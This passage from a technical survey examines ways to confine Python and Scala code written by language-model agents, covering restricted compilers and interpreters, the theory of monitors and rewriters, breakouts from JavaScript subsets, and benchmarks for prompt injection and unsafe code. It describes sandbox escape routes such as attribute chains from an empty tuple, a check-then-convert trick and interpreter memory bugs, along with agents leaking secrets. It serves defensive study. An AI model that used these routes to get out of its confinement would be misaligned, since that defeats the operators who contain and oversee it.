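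Models therefore write Python, but they must stay within the subset the compiler accepts. Mell and colleagues tried three ways to keep them there. The simplest was to describe the subset in the prompt. Another was to return the compiler's error messages to the model and let it try again. When a small model kept straying outside the subset, they trained it on 900 programs written by a larger model. Unlike errors from a running program, compiler errors appear before any call has happened, so trying again after one can't send a second report, which was the danger with STELP's repairs.

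The compiler comes from a related project. Mell, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *PopPy*, set out to make agents faster by running slow calls in parallel, and security was not their aim. PopPy accepts these parts of Python:

- assignments, tuples and operators
- `if`, `for` and `while`
- function definitions and calls
- `break`, `continue` and `return`

Mell and colleagues list a smaller set for Quasar: function calls, assignments to local variables, `if` and `for`. They leave out features such as classes and inheritance because, they say, models writing code actions "are trying to perform actions, not write complex software".

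PopPy's main restriction is on exceptions, Python's mechanism for reporting and handling errors. A program can raise an exception but can't catch one. PopPy runs ahead of slow calls to find more work, and it couldn't determine which line comes next if any call might jump to an error handler. Host functions can report a failure by returning a special value instead. If a host function raises an exception anyway, PopPy stops the whole program.

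The compiler works through an intermediate language called Bezoar, which still runs in order and still has changeable variables, but has far fewer constructs than Python. First it replaces convenient notation with plain function calls, so `total += price` becomes `total = iadd(total, price)` and `x.y` becomes `getattr(x, "y")`. It also makes every use of a changeable variable explicit, as a "load" or a "store". Finally it splits nested expressions so that each statement does one thing. The line `result = customer.lookup(name)` turns into five:

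```
r0 := load customer
r1 := getattr(r0, "lookup")
r2 := load name
r3 := r1(r2)
store result r3
```

The second half of the compiler removes mutable variables and control flow. It treats the program's memory as a dictionary, and each store creates a copy with one entry changed. For most variables, the compiler can avoid the dictionary and use new names instead. Loops that stop early need extra handling because a functional language has no way to jump out of a loop. If the price loop contained a `break` for when the total passed 50, the compiler would turn the loop's body into a function that returns the new total and a signal to continue or stop.

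The syntax tree doesn't show what `+=` will do, which is also why RestrictedPython guards it. With a number, `+=` produces a new value, but with a list it can change an object that other parts of the program may be using. In PopPy, a small controller checks the actual objects while the program runs and either starts the operation immediately or delays it until its turn.

Of these steps, the one that produces `getattr` matters most for security. Quasar's constants and results are ordinary Python objects, and external functions run in ordinary Python. An expression such as `().__class__.__base__`, the first step of the escape through an empty tuple, would become two calls to `getattr`. If the host offered Python's own `getattr` without restriction, the program could follow the same chain of attributes as in plain Python. Neither paper sets out a rule against such names, so a developer who uses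 the design for security would need to offer only selected methods, or a `getattr` that blocks dangerous names, as RestrictedPython's does. The small grammar does make it easy to see that the host grants attribute access.

In the PopPy paper, Mell and colleagues sketch a proof that the translated program makes the same external calls as the original, apart from changes of order that the developer has allowed. This guarantee also doesn't cover safety, because a correct translation will try to open the password file if the original does.

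### Monty's interpreter

Monty reads Python with the parser from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, and compiles it to bytecode. The standard Python interpreter also uses bytecode, but Monty runs its bytecode on an interpreter that Pydantic wrote from scratch in Rust. According to Pydantic's *Crate monty*, Monty contains no part of the standard interpreter and cannot call libraries written in C.

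In the price program, Monty runs the first two lines by itself. On the third it meets `send_report`, which the program never defined, and pauses. The host receives the name of the function and its arguments, and can answer like this:

```python
step = session.feed_start(program)
print(step.function_name, step.args)    # send_report (70,)
answer = send_report(*step.args)
step = step.resume({"return_value": answer})
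```

`session` is a running copy of the interpreter. Between the second line and the third, the host could log the request or wait for a person's approval. It can also resume the program with an error or a promise of a later result, without calling `send_report`. Developers who don't need this much control can give Monty a table of functions and let it handle each request automatically. As Pydantic's *Host Functions* explains, a name that is missing from the table produces Python's usual `NameError`.

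The program pauses in the same way at its last line, with a request to open `/etc/passwd`. If the developer has supplied neither directories nor a handler for such requests, the program gets a `PermissionError`. An ordinary Python program might get the same error from the operating system, but Pydantic points out that here the error occurs because there is no directory to search, not because a check blocked the path.

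By then the host has already sent the report. Monty handles requests as they come up, so it doesn't prevent effects that occur before a refusal. Quasar's compiler can at least reduce them.

The host can also save a paused program to disk and continue it the next day on another computer. Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that this is possible because the interpreter holds no open files, network connections or threads, so the host only has to save the interpreter's own memory. This is useful when a payment has to wait for a manager's approval. However, if the host saves the program while still answering one of its calls, Monty repeats the request when it restores the program, and a function like `send_report` could run twice. The host must also protect saved programs, because Monty doesn't fully check them when loading them. Someone who altered the saved data could corrupt the interpreter's memory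 or cause it to request different calls.

### Files, imports, the clock and memory

Only a fixed list of requests for files and operating-system services can reach the host. Pydantic's *Filesystem Access* lists 23, including `open`, `Path.read_text`, `Path.rename` and `os.getenv`, and a developer can add requests for the time and for pauses. This list is short to review compared with every attribute of every object in a Python process.

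A developer usually answers file requests by mounting a directory, which means making it appear at a chosen path inside Monty. The default mode lets the program read the real files but keeps its changes in memory and discards them afterwards. The host opens the directory once and performs every operation relative to it, so a path containing `..` can't lead outside. Requests for paths that no mounted directory covers go to the developer's own handler, if there is one.

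Such a handler is easy to get wrong. A rule that allows every path beginning with `/data` also allows `/database`, and even a correct path comparison doesn't stop a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, from leading outside the allowed directory. The same page therefore recommends using mounted directories rather than a handler to access real files.

Monty handles imports without using the host's import system. A program can import the modules that Monty includes, such as `json`, and any that the developer has provided. For other names, Monty requests a Python file in the program's working directory from the host and runs it under the same restrictions as the program. A program therefore gets no extra access by writing its own `helpers.py` in a mounted directory and importing it.

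The developer can also give the program an object from the host, such as a bank account. By default, the program can't use any of the object's attributes or methods, so the developer has to list each one to allow. In an example in the security documentation, the program can read the account's owner and balance and call `withdraw`, but can't call `close`. An allowlist is practical here because the host passes only a few objects to the program.

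The clock and random numbers are exceptions to Monty's rule against ambient authority. By default, a program can read the time, and Monty starts its random-number generator with unpredictable data from the operating system. Reading the time lets a program measure how long an operation takes, which can sometimes reveal secret information that the operation's output does not. A developer can freeze the clock and fix the random numbers, which also makes a run repeatable.

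A memory limit has to stop an operation before it uses too much memory. For example, the expression `'x' * 10**12` would create a string of a trillion characters. If a developer has set a limit, Monty calculates the string's size from the two operands and refuses the operation before reserving any memory for it. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* lists many operations that Monty checks this way, and the memory allocator enforces the limit for the rest.

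The time limit inside the interpreter doesn't count time spent compiling or running host functions. With this limit alone, a program could repeat a refused request forever, because the clock stops during each request. Monty therefore also limits the number of requests, to 1,000 per session by default. The limits on memory and running time are off unless the developer sets them. After either of these limits stops a program, the developer should end the session, because the interpreter's memory may be in an inconsistent state.

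### Leaving an operation out

A missing operation and a blocked one can look identical from inside the program, since both produce an error. They differ when an attacker finds an unexpected route, which can lead to the real `open` in RestrictedPython but only to Monty's own objects in Monty. For example, a program that followed a chain of attributes from an empty tuple in Monty would find none of the host's Python modules.

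STELP, for example, has to refuse `exec`. Pydantic's *The Python Subset* describes an earlier version of Monty that also lacked it. Pydantic has since added `exec` without giving programs any new access to the host, because Monty itself compiles the string passed to `exec` and runs it under the same limits as the code that called it.

Leaving operations out of a language also makes oversights safer, as an allowlist does. If Monty's developers forget to implement a function, a useful program fails and somebody reports it. They still have to be careful about what they add. Some standard modules are missing only because nobody has written them yet, but Pydantic leaves out others, such as `socket` and `subprocess`, because they would break the restriction.

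Even with fewer operations in the language, someone must still decide whether the program may read a particular file or email a particular person. Leaving operations out moves those decisions from the language to the host, where far fewer places need checks.

### What has to be trusted

All of these systems depend on several pieces of software, and a mistake does more damage in some of them than in others:

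| Mistake in | STELP and RestrictedPython | Quasar | Monty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser | a different program, which still has to pass the checks | a different program, but still in Quasar's grammar | a different program, or a crash |
| The compiler or rewriter | an operation without its guard | the wrong calls, but only to external functions | faulty bytecode, which might corrupt the interpreter |
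| The interpreter | possibly all the power of the host's process | a call to a function outside the permitted set | possibly all the power of a separate worker process |
| A host function | whatever the function can do | whatever the function can do | whatever the function can do |

The parser matters least for preventing escapes, because these systems run the same tree the parser produced, but it can still crash. Deeply nested code makes Monty's parser use memory that the memory limit doesn't count, so Monty scans longer programs for nesting before parsing them.

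Quasar's design helps most when the compiler has a bug. PopPy's compiler has 4,162 lines of Python, some of which language models helped to write, and it probably contains mistakes. A mistake could make a program charge the wrong customer. But the output is still a program in a small language, and a much simpler checker could confirm that it contains only permitted operations and functions. RestrictedPython lacks this protection, because its rewriter's output is ordinary Python bytecode and one missing guard may be enough for an escape. Monty is in between, because its bytecode has no instruction for opening a host file, but its interpreter relies on the compiler to describe each function correctly, and a wrong description could corrupt memory.

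Quasar's interpreter needs only a few rules, which makes it easier to check than a full Python interpreter. That advantage shrinks if the host offers many external functions. Mell and colleagues note that Quasar can support any Python library by treating its functions as external calls. Each of those functions then runs with the host's authority, however, and a large library may contain one that runs a string as code.

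Monty requires more trust in its interpreter because the interpreter has to implement strings, dictionaries, classes, regular expressions and the rest of its subset of Python. Pydantic points reviewers to the code that manages the interpreter's memory and the code for mounted directories. An interpreter counts the references to each object and reuses the object's memory when the count reaches zero. If a bug makes the count too low, the interpreter may put a new object in that memory while the program still holds a reference to the old one. In the worst case, an attacker can use this error to read or change memory outside the program and run machine code.

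Leaving an operation out of the language no longer protects anything once a program exploits a bug in the interpreter. Monty's version of Python can't open a file, but its interpreter is an ordinary process, and the operating system will let it open any file its user account has permission to open. Monty is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, but not logic errors or memory errors in code where programmers have turned off its checks. An outside tester in Pydantic's first bounty competition found a vulnerability in the interpreter, which Pydantic then patched.

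Pydantic responds by running the interpreter in a separate worker process, so a crash should end only the worker. Pydantic's *Pools* explains that Monty "can never be made fully crash-proof against memory errors". The separation also limits what an attacker gains by taking over the interpreter. The worker starts with none of the host's environment variables, which often contain access keys, and the host treats every message from it as untrusted. However, a worker normally serves up to 1,000 sessions, so an attacker who took one over could see later users' data. A developer whose users don't trust each other can have Monty start a new worker for every session.

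The worker is not a container, and the operating system doesn't restrict its access to files or the network. A developer who wants those restrictions has to add another layer. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, added one soon after Monty's release by compiling Monty to WebAssembly, a format that browsers run in isolation. An attacker would then have to break out of both Monty and WebAssembly. Pydantic's commercial version adds isolation by the operating system.

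None of these layers restrict host functions, because they run in the host with its full permissions. The most useful precaution is to make each function narrow. Pydantic contrasts `read_customer(id)`, which can return only a customer's record, with `read_file(path)`, which gives the program access to the filesystem. The host also has to check the arguments, since even a narrow function may let a program read customer records it has no reason to see.

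## What can be proved about restricted languages and program rewriting

A proof about a translator can cover every program a model might write, while tests cover only the attacks somebody tried. Computer scientists were working on such proofs long before language models wrote code, mainly to protect computers from programs received over the internet. Some of their theorems show limits on what any translator can guarantee. Others concern real systems, and trying to prove them also revealed bugs.

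### Soundness and transparency

A proof needs an exact statement of what the translator should achieve. Suppose the policy is that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. This program obeys it:

```python
send("Starting work")
text = read_file("notes.txt")
print(len(text))
```

This one does not:

```python
text = read_file("notes.txt")
if "urgent" in text:
    send(text)
```

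The second program may send nothing on most days, but it still breaks the policy, because a program obeys a policy only if all its possible runs do.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) sets two requirements for a program rewriter. Here, `M` is the original program, `R(M)` is the rewritten one, `P(M)` means "M obeys the policy" and `≈` means "behaves the same as".

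- **Soundness:** `P(R(M))` for every `M`. Whatever goes in, every run of the output obeys the policy.
- **Transparency:** if `P(M)`, then `M ≈ R(M)`. A program that already obeyed the policy behaves as before.

Soundness or transparency alone is easy to achieve. A rewriter can be sound by replacing every program with an empty one, or transparent by changing nothing. A rewriter that refuses any program containing both `read_file` and `send` is sound but not transparent, because it refuses the harmless first program.

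Guards can achieve both. The rewriter starts the program with `has_read = False` and replaces the two calls with these:

```python
def guarded_read(path):
    global has_read
    has_read = True
    return read_file(path)

def guarded_send(message):
    if has_read:
        raise PermissionError
    send(message)
```

In the first program, `has_read` is still false when the message is sent, so the guard has no effect. In the second, the guard intervenes only on days when the notes contain "urgent". The guard is sound as long as the program can't reset `has_read` or reach the real `send`.

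Whether a rewriter is transparent depends on how `≈` is defined. If two programs had to match step by step, no rewriter could insert a guard and remain transparent, because guards add steps. For an agent, a sensible definition would compare the programs' calls to host functions, including their number. By that definition, STELP's automatic retries can break transparency, because a program that should send one report may send two.

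Transparency guarantees nothing for a program that breaks the policy on even one possible run. A rewriter could therefore refuse the second program outright, even on a day with no urgent notes.

### What a monitor can enforce

The guards above form a monitor, a mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break the policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps so far and has no information about the program's future steps or what the program would have done with other data.

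The theorem is that if a monitor can enforce a policy `P`, there must be a test `OK` for individual runs that meets all of these conditions. Here `x` is a run, and `x[..i]` is its first `i` steps.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Run by run | A program obeys the policy exactly when each of its runs passes the test | `P(M)` ⇔ `OK(x)` for every run `x` of `M` |
| No recovery | Once a run has failed, nothing it does later can make it pass | `¬OK(x)` ⇒ `¬OK(xy)` for every continuation `y` |
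| Finite detection | Every failing run has already failed by some particular step | `¬OK(x)` ⇒ `¬OK(x[..i])` for some `i` |

Each condition follows from what the monitor can observe. It observes only one run, so it can't use information about others. It can't let a bad run continue on the chance that a later step will correct it, because the program might stop first. It has to act at a definite step, so the violation must be detectable by then.

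Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they all have the form "this bad thing never happens". The rule about sending after reading is one of them.

The rule that every paying customer must eventually receive the service fails finite detection, because the service might still come next however long the customer has waited. A monitor can stop the program from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the program deliver the service.

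A rule that a program's output must reveal nothing about a secret cannot be checked by looking at each run on its own. Checking it requires comparing the output with what the program would have produced in another run with a different secret.

A policy can meet all the theorem's conditions and still be unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule because time keeps passing even after it stops the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it. For the same reason, a host can kill a program after 200 milliseconds but can't promise that the customer will have an answer by then.

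### Why a checker cannot simply look ahead

It would be better to find every violation before the program starts. For a language as powerful as Python, no checker can do this without mistakes. The classic proof concerns a simpler question, whether a program ever finishes. Suppose somebody had written a function `halts(program, data)` that always answered correctly. Then somebody else could write this:

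```python
def contrary(source):
    if halts(source, source):
        while True:
            pass
```

When `contrary` runs on its own source code, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will finish, and it finishes if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no such function as `halts` can exist.

The halting problem also limits security checks. Adding `open("/etc/passwd")` after a program's last line creates a program that reaches that call only if the original code finishes. A checker that could always predict whether the call happens would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Hamlen and colleagues make this point about forbidden events in general. A checker that works in advance must refuse some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. A guard avoids this problem by checking the call when the program tries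 to make it.

No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish, but we can check whether a program finishes within 100 steps by running it for 100 steps. Enforcing such a limit also stops harmless programs that need more steps. Quasar avoids the question of whether a program finishes by leaving out `while`.

A limit must also be low enough to matter. STELP's test configuration allows 100,000 loop iterations and loops nested five deep. If the cap applies to each loop separately, five nested loops can run the innermost line this many times:

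100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10²⁵

At a billion iterations per second, that would take more than 300 million years. The cap guarantees that the program would eventually finish, but the 200-millisecond time limit is what protects the host.

### What rewriting adds

A rewriter can insert a monitor into the program, so it should be able to enforce every policy a monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues confirmed this and showed that a rewriter can also enforce policies a monitor can't. In the table below, "Static" means the policies a checker can enforce before the program runs, and "Monitor" and "Rewrite" mean the policies a monitor and a rewriter can enforce. "Detectable" means the policies for which some procedure eventually detects every program that breaks the policy, though it may run forever on a program that obeys it.

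| Theorem | In symbols | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A rewriter can enforce whatever a checker can, unless no program at all obeys the policy | Static ⊂ Rewrite | The rewriter runs the checker, returns a good program unchanged and replaces a bad one with a fixed harmless program |
| A monitor can enforce the policies that are both detectable and enforceable by rewriting | Monitor = Detectable ∩ Rewrite | Noticing a violation isn't enough, because the monitor must also be able to respond in time and without breaking the policy itself |
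| A rewriter can enforce some policies that no monitor can | Rewrite ⊄ Detectable | A rewriter can make a violation impossible without ever detecting one |
| No rewriter can enforce every policy | Rewrite ≠ all policies | Otherwise a rewriter could answer questions that no program can answer |

The result in the second row corrected the earlier theory. A monitor that can respond only by ending the program can't enforce a rule that the program must never end, even though that rule meets all of Schneider's conditions.

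The third row matters most for translators. In the paper's example, a directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, which is at least as hard as the halting problem. A rewriter can instead change the directory-listing operation to omit the file. This prevents programs from reacting to the file without changing the behaviour of programs that would have ignored it.

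The SQL rewriter of Pedro and colleagues also works without having to determine whether a query is an attack. The theory also explains why it gave a misleading customer count. A query that counts all customers depends on other people's rows, so it breaks the policy, and transparency doesn't require the rewriter to preserve its answer.

For the last row, the unenforceable policy is that a program must halt on at least one input. Suppose a rewriter could enforce it. For any program `M`, we can build a program `M'` that takes a number `i` and an input `s`, and halts only if `M` halts on `s` within `i` steps. By soundness, the rewritten `M'` halts on at least one such pair, so a search will eventually find one. We then run `M` on that `s` for `i` steps. If it halts, `M` obeys the policy. If it doesn't, the rewriter has changed how `M'` behaves, so by transparency `M'` broke the policy, and therefore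 `M` does too. This procedure would decide whether any program halts on at least one input, which is as hard as the halting problem, so no such rewriter can exist.

### Proofs about JavaScript subsets

These theorems concern idealised programs. Researchers have come closest to proofs about widely used translators in their work on JavaScript. Web pages often include third-party scripts, such as advertisements, and all the scripts on a page share one set of objects. The browser represents the page as a tree of objects called the DOM. A script can follow attributes from any DOM object to the browser window, and from there to the network and stored data, much as a Python program can follow attributes from an empty tuple to objects it was not given.

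Several companies built subsets of JavaScript to contain such scripts. Google's Caja translated a fairly ordinary form of JavaScript into a smaller language called Cajita. Yahoo!'s ADsafe used a checker, JSLint, to reject unsafe scripts, and gave the rest a library of about 1,800 lines through which they could change the page.

*Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, 2010) proves that a JavaScript subset based on Cajita is capability safe. Roughly, this means a script can reach an object only if it created the object, received it from other code, or can follow links to it from objects it already has. If a page gives two scripts objects with no links between them, neither script can interfere with the other. The paper also proves isolation for a more expressive subset that doesn't follow the capability model.

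Their proof doesn't cover the translation into Cajita. As with Quasar's compiler, a bug in the translation could change what a script does, but the script still couldn't escape as long as the translated code was in the subset they proved safe.

While analysing ADsafe, Maffeis and colleagues found three ways out of it. One was in a library function that created any type of page element except `script`, which can load new code. Its check looked roughly like this:

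```javascript
if (o != "script") { return document.createElement(o); }
```

JavaScript converts `o` to text twice here, once for the comparison and once to create the element. An attacker could pass an object that becomes "div" the first time and "script" the second. A Python guard could have the same flaw if it checked a path and then let the real `open` convert the path again. The guard has to convert the value once and use the result for both the check and the call.

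Another ADsafe function returned the browser's global object when a script called it without arguments, and a third leaked DOM objects directly. ADsafe's author, Doug Crockford, promptly fixed all three holes. Maffeis and colleagues also broke out of Facebook's subset, FBJS, by altering a built-in function that Facebook's own code relied on.

Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues then tried to prove ADsafe's library safe with a type checker (*ADsafety*, 2015, first published in 2011). A type describes which values an expression can have. They defined a type, `Widget`, for everything a script may hold, which includes numbers, text and wrapped page elements but no raw DOM objects. Then they checked that the library's public functions return only `Widget` values, whatever `Widget` values a script passes in.

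Their main theorem is that the type survives every step: if `p` has type `Widget` and one step turns `p` into `p'`, then `p'` has type `Widget`. By induction, the script never holds a forbidden object, however long it runs. They tested this method on four promises that they had obtained from ADsafe's author:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| A script can't load new code | Proved, after bug fixes |
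| A script can't obtain a raw DOM object | Proved, after bug fixes |
| A script can't change the page outside its own area | Not provable with their tools |
| Two scripts on a page can't communicate | False |

One of the bugs was in JSLint, which was supposed to stop scripts from using the name of a private field where the library kept raw DOM objects. A script could still write the name in quotes when it created an object, which let it build a fake page element. The library treated the fake as one of its own elements and passed it a real DOM object, from which the script could reach the window.

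Even the proved guarantees have gaps. The type checker could not check eleven lines of the library. Politz and colleagues tested, but did not prove, that every script JSLint accepts fits the `Widget` type. They also assumed that the page hasn't altered JavaScript's built-in objects, though many pages do. They chose not to prove that accepted scripts run without errors, because an error stops a script before it does harm. That is reasonable for soundness, but the proof therefore doesn't show that useful scripts still work.

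### Type-checking what the model writes

Two recent systems from EPFL, a university in Lausanne, type-check code actions. Both have the model write Scala, a language whose compiler checks types before a program runs.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let a developer leave a gap in a program for the model to fill. The developer writes a task and the type of the result, for example `agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")`. When the program reaches this line, the model writes a snippet, and the compiler checks the whole snippet in its surroundings before any of it runs. In one of the paper's examples the balance is 100 and the model writes:

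```scala
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The last line produces text, but the task requires an integer. Python would do the subtraction before the mismatch was detected. LACUNA rejects the snippet, so the balance stays at 100. If the host did not offer `open`, LACUNA, like Quasar's compiler, would also reject a Scala version of the price program before the report was sent. But an accepted snippet can still fail partway through.

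The compiler behaved as intended in all of about 400 test cases. When a model used LACUNA to answer hard research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of its snippets, and the model needed 0.7 retries per question on average. LACUNA did less well on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point loss is substantial, though the paper calls these results "on par". The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% and 33.2% respectively, and the compiler rejected 89% of its snippets in one part of the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen much less Scala than Python.

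Ordinary types don't restrict what a snippet does with data it is allowed to read. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add this restriction in TACIT, a system described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. In TACIT, a capability is an object that permits a particular effect, such as writing to a file `f`. Scala's experimental capture checker records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that turns text into text has the type `String -> String`, but if it also writes to `f`, its type is `String ->{f} String`.

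TACIT puts secret text in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can work on the contents only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only functions without capabilities:

```scala
secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)        // accepted
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })    // rejected
```

The result is another `Classified` value, so the protection lasts through any number of steps. If the program prints the result, the user sees the text and the model receives asterisks. This guards against the leak in which a program reads a customer's address and passes it to `send_report` on the next line.

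A monitor can't enforce this kind of policy exactly, because compliance depends on more than one run. The compiler can analyze all runs at once, but it enforces a stricter rule than necessary. For example, it would also reject a function that wrote only "started" to a log, which reveals nothing about the secret.

In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output when TACIT had wrapped the secrets. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The 120 trials that used prompt injection are weak evidence for the wrapper, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. The other 11, in which the user asked for secrets directly or posed as somebody with authority, are stronger evidence, because MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of them without the wrapper and in none with it.

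Both systems were also tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the results of tool calls. Across two models, the attacker succeeded in 1 of 1,926 trials against TACIT and 8 of 1,898 against LACUNA. In TACIT's one failure, the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. The policy allowed this because reviews are public. Zhao and colleagues point out that LACUNA can't stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs.

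Typed code need not make agents perform worse. On the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench, three models had success rates 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a software repair benchmark, MiniMax did slightly worse with TACIT (41.7% against 43.3%).

TACIT's underlying type system has computer-checked proofs. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds one for a newer version, in the proof checker Lean. But TACIT also needs Scala's "safe mode", which forbids features that could evade the type system, such as unchecked conversions between types. Odersky and colleagues say that a proof for safe mode is still to come. For now, the claim that TACIT prevents leaks rests on a proved core, the unproved restrictions of safe mode, and tests.

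### What the proofs assume

All such proofs assume that the checker and the executor interpret the program the same way. Python, for instance, treats the name `ｏｐｅｎ`, written in the wide letters of East Asian typesetting, as `open`. A separate checker that matches only the usual spelling would miss it. LACUNA avoids this mismatch by using one compiler to check the snippet and to produce the code that runs. ADsafe couldn't do this, because JSLint checked the script and each visitor's browser ran it.

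The proofs also depend on the mathematical model covering everything the real language can do. Schneider warns that enforcing a rule about sending messages requires identifying every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Politz and colleagues described the browser in about 500 lines of types, and a browser function that behaved differently from its description could have invalidated their result. Real systems also have effects that most models omit. For example, a program that runs longer when a secret begins with "A" reveals something about the secret without sending anything. Odersky and colleagues exclude such timing leaks from their claims.

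Finally, the proofs assume that the permitted functions are safe. TACIT's library contains code that its programmers have marked as safe by hand, and the compiler accepts those markings without checking them. The library can also let an agent run approved commands outside Scala, where the type system doesn't apply. If a developer approves a command that can run other programs, the agent can use it to do things that the compiler would have rejected.

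## Benchmark tests of blocking unsafe code

STELP has not been proven to block all unsafe code. The main evidence that it blocks such code comes from InjectedHumanEval, a benchmark of 164 safe and 470 unsafe programs that Shinde and colleagues built themselves. STELP blocked all the unsafe programs and correctly ran all but about three of the safe ones (98.1%). On the same programs, Meta's scanner CodeShield blocked 68% of the unsafe ones and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

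### The unsafe programs

The safe programs come from HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python exercises. One of them checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. To make the unsafe programs, Shinde and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a solution and a type of flaw to insert, and human reviewers removed the results that were incorrect or irrelevant. A flawed version of the exercise about close numbers might look like this:

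```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            open("log.txt", "a").write(str(a))
            if i != j and abs(a - b) < threshold:
                return True
    return False
```

The fourth line opens a file on every round and never closes it. This is one of 12 types of flaw in the benchmark, all from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The last column below shows which types CodeShield covers, in Shinde and colleagues' view.

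| Type of flaw | Example | Programs | CodeShield covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | run a user's text as code | 41 | yes |
| Unsafe reflection | let a user choose which module to load | 39 | no |
| Unsafe deserialization | load stored objects from an untrusted source | 39 | yes |
| Exposed files | open `/etc/passwd` | 35 | no |
| Unlimited use of resources | add to a list forever | 41 | no |
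| Unreleased resource | open a file and never close it | 32 | no |
| Out-of-bounds write | change item 10 of a five-item list | 34 | no |
| Untrusted code | download a program and run it | 45 | no |
| Deadlock | wait for a lock that never opens | 40 | no |
| Infinite loop | print a message forever | 50 | no |
| Type confusion | pass a number where the function needs something else | 36 | no |
| Heavy use of resources in a loop | start new threads forever | 38 | no |

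The prompt for Llama included instructions to make each flaw "really strong", explain it in comments and use only basic Python, but none to hide it. The benchmark therefore tests whether STELP stops obvious flaws, which is useful for judging protection against a careless model but provides little evidence about a clever attacker.

### Which controls did the blocking

Shinde and colleagues counted the errors with which STELP stopped the 470 unsafe programs:

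| Reason for stopping | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Function not on the allowlist | 311 | 66.2% |
| `while True` | 70 | 14.9% |
| Import not on the allowlist | 22 | 4.7% |
| Time limit | 19 | 4.0% |
| `KeyError` | 14 | 3.0% |
| Call stack too deep | 11 | 2.3% |
| `TypeError` | 9 | 1.9% |
| `OverflowError` | 6 | 1.3% |
| Forbidden type of syntax node | 5 | 1.1% |
| Loops nested too deep | 2 | 0.4% |
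| Division by zero | 1 | 0.2% |

The two allowlists of names stopped 333 programs (71%), while the check on syntax nodes stopped only five. One would expect this if harmful calls usually have the same syntactic structure as useful ones.

An allowlist of names can block flawed code without detecting the flaw. In the example above, STELP would block the program because it calls `open`, not because it fails to close the file. It would also block a corrected version that uses Python's `with` statement to close the file automatically.

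That does no harm in these exercises. Each one takes some values and returns another, so a program that opens a file is almost certainly doing something it shouldn't. A short list of functions can therefore separate harmless programs from harmful ones almost perfectly. Such a list would separate an agent's programs less well, because the harmless ones may need to read a file, call a booking service or send an email, and the harmful ones will use the same functions.

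Another 32 programs ran into limits on time, stack depth or nested loops. A developer who raised these limits for an agent would have to test those programs again.

The remaining 30 are harder to interpret because ordinary Python also raises a `KeyError` when a program looks up a missing dictionary entry, a `TypeError` when it uses the wrong kind of value, and an error when it divides by zero. Some of these programs may have stopped only because they crashed by themselves, which would not be evidence for the defence. A `KeyError` could also come from STELP's own table of variables, if the program used a name that STELP hadn't recorded. If none of the 30 counted as a deliberate block, the score would be 440 out of 470, or 93.6%.

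Some of the flaws hardly exist in Python. In a language such as C, writing past the end of an array can corrupt other data, but in Python, trying to change item 10 of a five-item list raises an error. Out-of-bounds writes and type confusion together account for 70 of the 470 programs. Shinde and colleagues don't report how many of the programs do harm without STELP, which they could have measured by running all of them in ordinary Python inside a virtual machine. They also don't report which controls stopped which types of flaw.

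### What a perfect score can show

A benchmark's results can depend heavily on how its tasks were chosen. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on code from three language models. On a benchmark containing only tasks whose sample solutions had already set off a scanner, the scanners flagged 80% to 94% of the programs that worked but were insecure. On another benchmark, without that selection, they flagged 4% to 6%.

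InjectedHumanEval similarly favoured STELP, because Shinde and colleagues had fitted the configuration to these same safe programs. They don't report the score before the final tuning or test the configuration on unsafe programs from another source. The 98.1% therefore measures how well they fitted the configuration to the exercises and can't be used to predict how many new programs would run.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of fixed checks on the actions of coding agents. The checks blocked 93.9% of attacks before the developers fitted them to the test and 100% afterwards. The first figure is the better guide to new attacks, but for STELP only a score from after fitting exists. The paper also tests a small language model as a judge, which blocked every attack, but only by refusing 98.3% of the harmless actions.

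If the 470 programs were a random sample of the attacks STELP will face, its true blocking rate would be above 99.2% with 95% confidence. This is only limited reassurance, because attackers don't pick programs at random, and once an attacker finds one that gets past STELP, every later attempt can use it.

Nobody in this test tried to get around STELP. In *RedCodeAgent* (2025), an automated attacker that revised its requests after each failure got a coding agent to do harm in 72% of cases, compared with 55% for fixed requests. Adding Meta's LlamaFirewall package did not lower the 72% rate.

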